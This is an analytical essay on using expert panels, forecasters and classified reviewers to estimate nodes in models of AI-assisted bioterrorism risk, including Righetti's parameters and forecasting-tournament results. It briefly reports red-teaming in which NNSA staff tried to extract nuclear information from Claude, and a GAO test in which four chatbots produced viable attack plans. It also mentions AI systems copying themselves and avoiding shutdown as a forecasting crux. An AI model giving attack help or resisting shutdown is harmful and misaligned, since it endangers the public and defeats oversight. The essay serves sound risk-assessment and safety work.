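B works about twice as often as A for both groups, so a government that strengthened its defences against A would push attackers towards the more effective method. Before using success rates from incident data, a team should therefore ask terrorism researchers which attackers chose each method and why.

The National Research Council also suggested removing the estimate of how often terrorists start an attack, which it considered a distraction. This makes sense for comparing defences, since the same frequency multiplies the result for each. But an AI developer needs the estimate to calculate expected deaths per year. The developer could sensibly use a model to calculate how attackers choose between targets or methods, and ask experts directly how many people would try to cause mass harm at all under stated defences.

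### The record of political and intelligence forecasters

In 2005, the office of US Senator Richard Lugar published a survey of experts on national security and weapons proliferation. According to Righetti, the experts estimated a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. No terrorist used a nuclear weapon or caused mass deaths with a biological one in that time. Insurgents in Iraq did blow up trucks carrying chlorine in 2007, which counts as a chemical attack under some definitions.

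*Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of about 60 experts, who could revise their answers in later rounds after seeing the group's. The average estimate for a large-scale biological attack within ten years was above 50%, but individual answers covered almost the whole scale. No such attack has become public since, but this is weak evidence against the average, because a decade without an attack is only twice as likely if the true chance was close to zero as if it was 50%. We can learn more from the spread, because experts at opposite ends of the scale can't all have been well informed.

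Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers more than 80,000 forecasts by 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. On average, these experts did worse than a rule that gave each of three possible outcomes an equal chance. Specialists did little better than well-read people from other fields, and simple statistical rules beat both. Experts who drew on many ideas were more accurate than those who explained everything with one big theory.

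Brown and Cox cite Tetlock's book as evidence that the best experts can't usefully predict what other nations, combatants or leaders will do. They ignore the differences between experts, which a team recruiting a panel most needs to know. Most of the questions Tetlock asked concerned events such as elections and economic growth, so his results apply more directly to the conduct of states than to that of lone terrorists.

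Intelligence analysts have a better record. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts distinguished well between events that happened and events that didn't. They were also well calibrated, and when they erred, they were usually too cautious. Senior analysts did better than junior ones.

This doesn't prove that analysts are better forecasters than Tetlock's experts, because the two groups answered different questions. Analysts may write mostly about matters they have good information about. But the study is evidence against the claim that nobody can forecast the behaviour of foreign governments.

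Superforecasters have good records too, mostly on questions that resolve quickly. Williams describes a 2022 tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 14 of them specialists in biological risk. The specialists expected more deaths overall from engineered pathogens than the superforecasters did, but the two groups gave fairly similar answers when asked about specific paths, such as an attack by a state or a leak from a laboratory. Either some forecasters hadn't connected their overall estimates with their estimates for individual paths, or the specialists had other paths in mind. Williams considers it an open question whether superforecasters' short-term accuracy carries over to questions like these. Eight of the 14 specialists were graduate students, and the organisers had recruited partly among people who study existential risk, so these specialists don't represent the field.

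None of these studies separately scored former operators, such as people who once planned attacks or infiltrated groups that did. They may know in detail how one group chose its targets and why it abandoned a plan. That knowledge is useful for modelling attackers' choices, but helps little in estimating how many people worldwide would attempt an attack.

### How Righetti estimates how many would try

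R is Righetti's number of people per million who try in a given year. Part of the case for a low R is that most terrorists don't want to kill as many people as possible, and that a contagious disease could also kill their own supporters. Al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which don't spread from person to person. But lone attackers may have fewer supporters to protect, and some extremist ideologies favour mass death.

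He then turns to comparisons with other kinds of violence and belief:

| Basis | Attempts per million people a year | How he uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Past attempts to obtain biological weapons | 0.01 for science graduates | Estimate |
| Plots to kill US presidents | 0.1 | Estimate |
| Number of people with certain extreme beliefs × share who act violently on such beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Lower bound |
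| Survey of biosecurity specialists and superforecasters | 1 to 100 for biology PhDs; 0.01 to 100 for science graduates | Upper bound |

For the first row, Righetti starts with 13 people who pursued biological agents between 1993 and 2024, about half of whom seem to have had science degrees. A colleague's review of the cases found about two science graduates who might have chosen an epidemic agent if they could. He therefore divides two attempts by 200 million person-years. He thinks that some cases may have gone unrecorded and that few attackers would go as far as engineering a virus, and he assumes these two errors roughly cancel.

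The comparison with presidents depends on a similar assumption. Righetti thinks attempts to cause an epidemic are probably more than ten times rarer than plots against presidents, but he also thinks public records miss many attempts, so he uses the recorded rate of plots unchanged. He divides 32 plots since the Second World War by 400 million person-years, which over about 80 years implies a population of only five million. Using the whole US population would give a rate below 0.002 per million person-years, about 50 times lower. A statistician should check which population the attackers came from before a terrorism panel discusses their motives.

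The specialists' upper bounds are hard to believe. At 100 attempts per million, the world's 150,000 biology PhDs would make 15 attempts a year. Righetti suspects that some respondents misunderstood the question. Many respondents were experts on laboratories or biosecurity policy, not on terrorists. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes a US intelligence official who warned in 2006 that looking only at technology can lead people to imagine unrealistic nightmares. The official saw adversaries' intentions and capabilities as the key questions.

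Righetti's value for science graduates, 0.03 per million, is close to the geometric mean of his two estimates. He sets the value for PhDs ten times higher because they are more aware that such an attack is possible and are more likely to succeed. The chief suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was an anthrax researcher.

His baseline rates imply about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, or almost 80 over 30 years: two a year by people without a science degree, 0.6 by science graduates and 0.045 by biology PhDs. One public database lists only 48 attempts by individuals to obtain a biological agent of any kind. Either most attempts never become public, or R is too high for the larger groups. Police and intelligence analysts are best placed to judge which explanation is right.

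### How much the result depends on R

The table starts from Righetti's baseline and, for biology PhDs only, moves one value at a time from the bottom to the top of his 90% range.

| Value changed | Range | Annual chance of an epidemic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: number of people | 40,000 to 400,000 | 0.08% to 0.37% | 4.4 |
| L: laboratory success | 5% to 50% | 0.08% to 0.35% | 4.3 |
| O: getting past obstacles and the police | 40% to 100% | 0.12% to 0.23% | 1.9 |
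| R: attempts per million a year | 0.03 to 3 | 0.06% to 1.26% | 19 |

R matters far more than any of the others. If the team can run only one more panel, it should probably recruit people who study attackers rather than more virologists.

The effect of R also depends on laboratory success. In Righetti's simulations, the expected deaths start at about 2,000 a year. Raising only science graduates' laboratory success, to 10%, brings them to just under 10,000. Raising only their R, to one per million, brings them to about 33,000, and making both changes brings them above 100,000.

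His assumption that AI help would double R for people without a biology PhD is therefore important, but there is little direct evidence for it. Righetti's values could justify a larger increase. He estimates that PhDs are 20 times as likely as science graduates to succeed in the laboratory and ten times as likely to try. If PhDs were more likely to try only because they were more likely to succeed, R would be proportional to about L^0.77. Raising graduates' chance of success from 1% to 11% would then multiply their R by about six. Applying the same rule to people without a science degree would also give a factor of about six. The annual chance of an epidemic would then be about 3.8%, compared with 1.4% if R doubles and 0.81% if it doesn't change.

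The true effect is probably smaller than a factor of six, because PhDs also know about different subjects. Attackers would also have to notice that their odds had improved. Righetti reports that some people with extremist ideologies have experimented with AI, but this doesn't show that they plan to cause an epidemic. He also cites a 2022 study by Parachini and Gunaratna, which suggests that COVID-19 did not make biological weapons more prominent in the thinking of ISIS or al-Qaeda. If so, even a pandemic that everyone noticed didn't change those groups' plans, though lone attackers may respond differently.

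Attack rates can also change quickly without AI. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. Terrorism researchers should therefore give R for a stated period and say which events would make them revise it.

The reviewers of Righetti's model didn't settle the question. The median superforecaster's range for science graduates was 0.01 to 1 per million, about three times as high as his. All the reviewers had read his draft, so their answers aren't independent of his. Going by their short biographies, only one of the six experts, Gary Ackerman, had led a research group on terrorism and unconventional weapons. The others mostly had backgrounds in biology, chemistry or statistics.

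### States

There are few governments, and the team can name the ones that matter, so it can ask about each one rather than use a rate per million people, which makes no sense for governments. It should also ask separately whether a government will start a weapons programme, use the weapon, or give it to somebody else, because these decisions depend on different things.

Capability is usually less of an obstacle for a state. Righetti cites estimates that South Africa spent about $30 million on biological weapons, Iraq $80 million and the Soviet Union $35 billion. If a state could already succeed without AI, a model of its attacks depends mainly on its intentions. AI could still matter if it made a programme cheaper or easier to hide.

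The historical starting point for a forecast differs by type of attacker. In the 2022 tournament, most forecasters started from a rate of zero for non-state groups killing at least 1,000 people with a biological weapon. For states, they usually counted Japan's use of such weapons against China in the Second World War. They disagreed about whether to include failed attempts and cases where someone would have used a weapon but didn't have one.

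Many also doubted that a state would gain much from a weapon it couldn't aim when it already had bombs and bullets. Others thought that a state without nuclear weapons might want such a weapon as a deterrent, or that new technology might make it easier to target. Virologists can say whether a targeted weapon is possible. Whether a government would want one depends on its rivals, its military plans and what its leaders fear, so that question requires people who know the country.

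A suitable division is:

| Node | Panel | Additional check |
|---|---|---|
| How many individuals or small groups try | Terrorism researchers and police analysts | A statistician checks the populations; superforecasters give separate estimates |
| Which target or method they choose | Terrorism researchers and former operators | The team calculates the choice and compares it with past cases |
| Whether a named state starts a programme | Regional specialists, intelligence analysts and arms control experts | Superforecasters estimate shorter-term signs, such as a change in spending |
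| Whether a state uses a weapon | Regional specialists and military analysts | The panel answers separately for peace, a limited war and a threat to the government's survival |

Some of the best evidence on these nodes is secret, which affects whom the team can recruit. Within each community, Tetlock's results are a reason to prefer people who use several explanations over those known for one strong theory. The team can ask candidates to describe a past attack or crisis that surprised them and how it changed their views. It should also ask what would make the attacker give up, wait or choose another target. An expert who can't name anything that would is probably assuming that the attacker's behaviour is fixed, so the team shouldn't use that expert's estimate to judge a new defence.

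## Using experts who hold classified or hazardous knowledge

Some of the people who know most about attackers and weapons hold classified knowledge that they can't legally share. Others have unclassified knowledge that could still help an attacker. A modelling team can use both kinds of expert but has to handle them differently.

### State secrets and hazardous knowledge

Governments restrict classified information to people who have a security clearance and need the information for their work, and anyone who passes it on can go to prison. Hazardous knowledge may have no such protection. A virologist who knows which published experiments would most help an attacker may be free to list them, and has to decide whether that would be wise.

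An expert with hazardous knowledge can join an ordinary panel as long as the members agree on what they will write down, but one with state secrets needs an approved room, approved computers and an official who decides what information may leave the room.

Governments can also restrict unclassified information. On 30 July 2026, the US Department of Defense took 25 years of unclassified reports on weapons tests off its public website (The Straits Times, *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view*, 2026). The department argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of weaknesses. Readers now need an access card that requires an FBI background check. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that hiding faults in weapons could cost service members their lives. A team should record the title and date of every public document behind an estimate,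 because a later reviewer may be unable to find the document.

The Pentagon's argument also applies to risk models. Each node may be harmless by itself, but a complete list of obstacles, with the chance of getting past each, shows an attacker where the defences are weakest.

Companies keep some material private for reasons other than security. The public version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) leaves out company secrets and unfinished analyses as well as information that could help attackers. The team should ask why material was withheld, because a confidentiality agreement may be enough to protect a company secret.

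### Which nodes need closed knowledge

Righetti estimated every parameter of his bioterrorism model without classified evidence, so an open estimate is possible for each node. The team has to judge how much classified or hazardous knowledge might change each estimate. The table roughly divides the nodes on that basis.

| Node | Open evidence | What closed knowledge could add | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
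| A and D: number of people; deaths | Education statistics; records of past epidemics | Little | None |
| L: difficulty of the laboratory work | Trials, surveys of virologists | Which steps stop most people | Hazardous |
| O: suppliers' part | Published rules, interviews with companies | Which orders get through screening | Hazardous or commercial |
| O: policing part | Court records | How police find plots | Secret |
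| R: how many try | Known attempts, comparisons | Plots that never became public | Secret |
| E: whether the attacker identifies a suitable virus | Surveys of specialists | Which viruses, and why | Hazardous |
| Whether a state has a weapons programme | Treaty declarations, satellite images | Intercepted messages, informants | Secret |

The case for a closed panel is strongest for R, because the result depends on it most and public records probably omit many attempts. For hazardous nodes, an expert's estimate often reveals much less than the reasoning behind it. A virologist can, without naming any virus, estimate a 50% chance that an attacker identifies a suitable one.

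### What recent arrangements let out

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after America's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's AI models since 2024. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous information out of Claude in a secure environment, then listed warning signs that distinguish conversations about building weapons from those about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, which used it to build a filter with help from the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

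Anthropic tested the filter without seeing the classified knowledge behind the list or sharing users' conversations with the government. It wrote hundreds of artificial prompts based on examples from the NNSA, which confirmed that the filter's scores matched the right labels. The filter caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

Outsiders can infer from these three numbers that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. Harmful conversations are rare in real use. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and finding no false alarms among 80 is compatible with a true rate of false alarms of almost 4%. Anthropic did find false alarms in real use, when events in the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons. A second step, which reviewed flagged conversations together, identified these conversations as harmless.

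The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main civilian testing body, has wider access. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026 by NIST, which houses CAISI, reports more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

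In June, the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, although it kept testing models internally. By late 2026, CAISI had been renamed CAISSI, had no permanent director and still wasn't publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Critics quoted in the article fear that the White House could alter or mute its findings.

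Some results still reach the public through a partner. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test of 600 chemistry questions that experts selected and people with doctorates reviewed. Scale AI published overall scores, and the best models answered about 67% of the questions correctly. It kept the test data private so that AI models couldn't learn from it.

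*Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, makes part of the testing classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says that a small group of security officials will write a classified test of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The White House said in August that the framework was ready, but it released neither the document nor the measures it would use, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026).

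Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, who sometimes publish its findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the institute but none found by CAISI, its US counterpart. However, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits both governments' testers with finding weaknesses in its safeguards, which the company then improved.

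The British institute's access to new models depends on decisions made by others. In September 2026 the institute said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, and the White House had reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from British testers until a US review. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that by October the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the minister didn't name them all.

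The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, needed no agreement because it tested four public chatbots covertly in spring 2026. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, all four helped plan an attack, and experts the GAO consulted judged that the attacks would work. The GAO published the findings but withheld the prompts, the technical details and which chatbot received which task. A modelling team can therefore use the result as evidence that safeguards fail, but not to compare companies. The team also can't use it to estimate how many attackers could carry out such a plan.

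### A closed panel inside an open model

A modelling team can adapt these arrangements to estimate a single node. The example here is R for biology PhDs.

1. **Define the variable in public.** The interface sheet might ask for the number of attempts a year per million biology PhDs, including plots that the police stop early. An official who decides what may leave the room reads the question before anyone else does.
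2. **Record an open answer.** A panel without clearances estimates the node from public evidence, and the team stores the answer before the closed panel starts.
3. **Let the closed panel answer twice.** Each member estimates the node from the same public evidence, studies the secret evidence in private with the others, and estimates it again. New members should give their first answer before they see any secrets, since nobody can forget them on request.
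4. **Return a distribution and a rationale.** The panel releases a low value, a median and a high value. It also says what kind of evidence changed its answer, in which direction, and how much its members disagreed.
5. **Bring in a second cleared reviewer.** This person comes from another organisation and makes a separate estimate before seeing the panel's. The reviewer then checks that the panel answered the question on the sheet, didn't count a safeguard that belongs to another node, and described its evidence fairly.
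6. **Keep the full record.** The secure file includes each member's answers and reasons, so that a cleared auditor can examine them later.

The Federation of American Scientists found that, under the executive order, nobody outside can catch the standard-setter's errors. The fifth step addresses this weakness. The federation suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. But they do work for some of the agencies whose judgement they would check, so they are more independent of industry than of government. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop similarly argued that an organisation shouldn't audit developers it also provides services to.

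The team should agree on the terms of release before the closed panel meets, because it may not be able to get anything afterwards. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to hand over key documents to a non-profit, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

### Questions and results that reveal a secret

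A public question such as "How often do suppliers miss orders that someone has split between several companies?" reveals that somebody considers this a weakness. The team can instead ask a broader question in public, such as what share of attackers get past suppliers, and let the closed panel break it down in private. It can also send the closed panel the same standard list of questions for every safeguard, so that the choice of questions reveals nothing. Updates can be just as revealing, because if one safeguard's value drops sharply a week after an incident, readers will guess that the two are connected.

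Workshop participants thought that a model's structure was often more useful to share than its values, which may be more sensitive. They favoured tiers of disclosure, in which a reader's clearance or legal duties determine how much he or she sees. But withholding a value from the public doesn't protect it if everything else is open. Suppose a government keeps R for biology PhDs secret but announces that, with the secret value, the annual chance of an epidemic in Righetti's model is 0.54%. Anyone can work backwards. The chance that a release becomes an epidemic is 20%, the other two groups contribute 0.00264 successful releases a year, and each attempt per million PhDs adds 0.0201. So:

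R = (0.0054 ÷ 0.2 − 0.00264) ÷ 0.0201 ≈ 1.2 per million

If the total, R, is too sensitive to release, the government has to publish either a wide range for R or only the decision that R supports.

The team often needs less than the full distribution. Suppose a developer will add a safeguard if the annual chance of an epidemic exceeds 0.5%. With the other values unchanged, that happens when R for biology PhDs exceeds about 1.1 per million. The team can publish this threshold and ask the closed panel only for the probability that R exceeds it. Outsiders can then check everything except that probability, and they know exactly how much the decision depends on it.

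### Comparing the open and closed answers

The procedure's three sets of estimates show why the panels disagree. In the example below, the open panel's estimate is Righetti's baseline value, and the closed panel's answers are invented.

| Who estimates R for biology PhDs | Attempts per million a year | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Open panel | 0.3 | 0.17% |
| Closed panel, public evidence only | 0.9 | 0.41% |
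| Closed panel, all evidence | 1.2 | 0.54% |

The closed panel's final answer is four times the open panel's, but the secret evidence raised it by only a third. The rest of the gap existed when both panels had the same evidence. Raising the open panel's answer by a third would give 0.4 per million and an annual chance of 0.21%. A minister told only that "classified evidence" supports 0.54% would greatly overestimate how much that evidence changed the result.

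The closed panel may still be right, because its members may understand the public evidence better. But the two panels can debate that evidence without anyone needing a clearance. Outsiders can also check the closed panel's answer against public facts. For example, it can't imply fewer attempts than court records already show.

Sometimes the secret evidence will account for most of the gap. If ricin incidents are more than 30 times as common as public records suggest, as some of Righetti's experts believed, an open panel could reason perfectly from those records and still be badly wrong. The team should then run the model with both answers and publish both results where it can. If the results lead to different decisions, the decision-maker or a cleared representative should see the secret evidence before acting.

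Even a well-informed closed body may have little influence. The US government restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable only days after CAISI had apparently tested the technology, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations seemed to have little effect on what happened. If a body publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether decision-makers followed its evidence.

### Who gets into the room

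Clearances narrow the choice of experts for reasons unrelated to skill. Governments mostly give them to their own citizens, and usually to people who work for security agencies or their contractors. Looking for threats all day may lead these people to expect more threats, and their employers' budgets may depend on their estimates. Intelligence analysts have a good forecasting record, but that record doesn't measure how well they would estimate an event as rare as a biological attack. For a joint node, the team would need people who know AI, know the domain and have a clearance. A cleared specialist and an AI tester can work as a pair if the tester needs to see only the question.

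Members of a closed panel may also have read the same few intelligence reports, which can make their errors correlated. If the errors of n equally good experts have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.8, five experts are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones. The second reviewer should therefore ask how many separate sources the panel relied on, and whether any of them could be mistaken or deliberately false.

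Experts with hazardous knowledge have their own reasons not to take part. For example, a supplier's employee who says that its screening misses dangerous orders may expose the company to a lawsuit before it can fix the problem. Workshop participants suggested legal protection for people who report such risks in good faith. Until that protection exists, an independent body could collect the experts' answers and pass on only a combined figure for several companies.

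A new clearance can take months, which is too slow for a panel that has to judge a particular AI model. Under the executive order, participating developers are asked to give the government up to 30 days with a model before its first release to selected partners. A team that starts recruiting when the model arrives will miss that period. The team should instead keep a standing panel of people who already have clearances, and ask them in advance how many attackers would try at several assumed success rates. When a new model arrives, testers without clearances can estimate the success rate, and the team can look up the panel's answer for that rate.

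## When domain experts and generalist forecasters disagree

Panels can also disagree when they have the same evidence. Some groups of domain experts have given estimates of the chance that AI or a disease wipes out humanity that are around a hundred times as high as superforecasters' estimates, but the two groups nearly agree on when AI will match human professionals. A modelling team that recruits both should expect to see both large gaps and near agreement, sometimes in the same model.

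### The persuasion tournament

The largest comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest between 89 superforecasters and 80 experts that Williams describes. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that the organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second discussion, after which everyone forecast again.

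The table gives each group's median forecasts for events before 2100. Catastrophe means that at least 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left alive.

| Event | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% | 6 |
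| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by disease | 1.01% | 0.012% | 84 |

The first two rows come from the organisers' *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the rows on AI come from the tournament's main report by Karger and colleagues (2023), and the last row comes from Williams. The last row is the least reliable, because only seven of the 14 specialists in biological risk were still answering at the end.

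The gap between the experts and the superforecasters widens as the event gets worse. Dividing each group's median forecast for extinction by its median for catastrophe implies that the experts thought about 30% of catastrophes would end in extinction, and the superforecasters about 11%. These ratios only roughly describe what any individual believed, but they suggest that the groups differ most about how likely a catastrophe is to end in extinction.

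The tournament's organisers offered cash prizes for accuracy and hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce forecasts both groups could accept. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the groups did not converge.

### Accuracy so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, not a statistically significant gap. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

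The similar scores conceal different mistakes:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability given to the results AI achieved on four tests | 24.6% | 9.7% | All four happened |
| Of these, gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | Happened in July 2025 |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $3.50 per kg | $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
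| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 600,000 tonnes | 320,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |

The experts expected faster progress in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. If people who work on a technology tend to expect fast progress in it, the AI experts may have done better partly because AI happened to advance quickly. Two fields are too few to distinguish this explanation from superior knowledge.

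Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it showed no sign of beating the trend rule.

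### The search for a crux

The Forecasting Research Institute next tried to find out why the groups disagreed about AI. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

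After eight weeks of reading and debate in 2023, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because AI risk was getting attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, usually by 2030. A forecaster can't expect an answer to move the estimate in a particular direction, since any expected change should already be in it. A crux is valuable if the possible answers lead to very different estimates. In one of the institute's illustrations, a worried participant starts at 25% and considers an event with a 20% chance of happening. The estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7%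 if it didn't:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if it did, and the other group would worry less if it didn't. But learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between the median pair of participants by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

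Most questions mattered to only one side. The worried group's best cruxes were about research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. AI's near-term effect on the economy, a common topic of debate, wasn't a strong crux for either group.

The two groups agreed about much of what would happen before a catastrophe. The sceptics thought there was a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group thought there was an 88% chance. But the worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for them to kill everyone, and how well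 society would respond.

The median forecasts were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics when the question covered the next thousand years and included other severe harms, such as the loss of half the population. Because both the period and the list of harms changed, this comparison doesn't show how much of the original gap is about timing.

The institute chose these participants because they disagreed, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% doesn't measure how far apart experts and superforecasters typically are. The study is better evidence that well-informed people can understand each other's arguments and still disagree by a factor of more than a hundred.

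### A panel on which the groups agree

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median chance of 80% that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

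Under the definition, an AI system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

A difference of three years is small compared with the range of the experts' forecasts. Again assuming AGI arrived this century, they gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which reports earlier results from the panel, found that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

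Superforecasters were no longer more cautious than experts about the short term. The median superforecaster predicted that in 2028 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the median expert predicted 2030. Superforecasters had also revised their views more. On a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society, their average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06, which cut the gap roughly in half.

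The AGI question is about what panelists will believe, so the answer depends both on the technology and on how readily people would recognise it. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its first post on the panel, after readers found an error in how it presented a question of this kind.

The worried participants and sceptics in the adversarial collaboration also gave similar forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive, but they disagreed enormously about what would follow. Asking for the risk at each level of AI capability would therefore probably leave much of the disagreement about risk unresolved.

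### Eleven reviewers of one model

Righetti's bioterrorism model is a rare case that shows how experts and forecasters disagree on individual nodes. He chose six experts, partly because they had published differing views, and the institute recommended five superforecasters who had given good answers in its 2025 biorisk study. Each reviewer was to spend about five hours on the task. They estimated every parameter, saw the product of their estimates, and then gave a final answer that could differ from it.

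| Node | Superforecasters | Experts | Righetti |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people without a science degree | 60–250 million | Close to Righetti | 100–400 million |
| O: share of the same group who get past obstacles and the police | Lower than Righetti | 5.5–40% | 10–70% |
| R: attempts per million science graduates a year | 0.01–1 | Close to Righetti | Up to 0.3 |
| E: chance that a release becomes an epidemic | Varies by type of attacker | Varies by type of attacker | The same for all |

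The overall risk estimates look much closer together than the estimates for individual parts of the model. The median for all 11 reviewers was a 0.1% annual chance of an epidemic without AI, compared with Righetti's 0.15%. The six experts' median was 0.2%, so at least three of the five superforecasters must have answered about 0.1% or less. Yet the median superforecaster expected more attempts than Righetti did. These superforecasters must have chosen lower values for other parts of the model, or lowered the result in their final answers.

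The experts' answers contain a similar trade-off:

| Estimate | Experts, without AI → with AI | Righetti, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 75,000 → 350,000 | 89,000 → 981,000 |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.2% → 0.6% | 0.15% → 1.05% |

The experts thought fewer people would be capable than Righetti did, especially with AI, but in both cases their figures imply about 1.6 times as much risk per capable person as his.

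These differences matter when AI changes one node. Suppose one reviewer expects 0.3 attempts per million people a year, each with a 1% chance of success, and another expects 0.03 attempts, each with a 10% chance. Both predict 0.003 successful attacks per million people a year. If AI raises the chance of success to 20%, the first reviewer's prediction rises to 0.06 and the second's to 0.006, a tenfold difference.

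The reviewers disagreed more within each group than between groups, and some reviewers' ranges for the same parameter didn't overlap. For example, four reviewers argued that people with technical degrees were less likely to become violent extremists, and two argued the opposite. The close totals are weak evidence that Righetti is right, because all the reviewers had read his reasoning first.

### Why the groups disagree

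Some of the gap probably comes from who becomes an expert. People who believe an engineered disease could end civilisation have more reason to study the subject. The tournament's organisers, who recruited partly through existential-risk organisations, thought their biorisk experts were probably more worried than a typical audience at a health security conference. In the 2025 biorisk study, which recruited specialists from laboratories and think tanks, experts and generalist forecasters gave similar answers, but they were forecasting a much smaller disaster than extinction.

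Experts can reply that good arguments also draw people into a field, so their worry may come from what they learned. Superforecasters are a selected group too, since they earned the title mostly on short-run questions, which may reward people who expect little to change. Other generalists don't always share their views. In 2021, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 0.17% chance that disease would kill more than 95% of humanity by 2100, while the superforecasters gave 0.012% for extinction.

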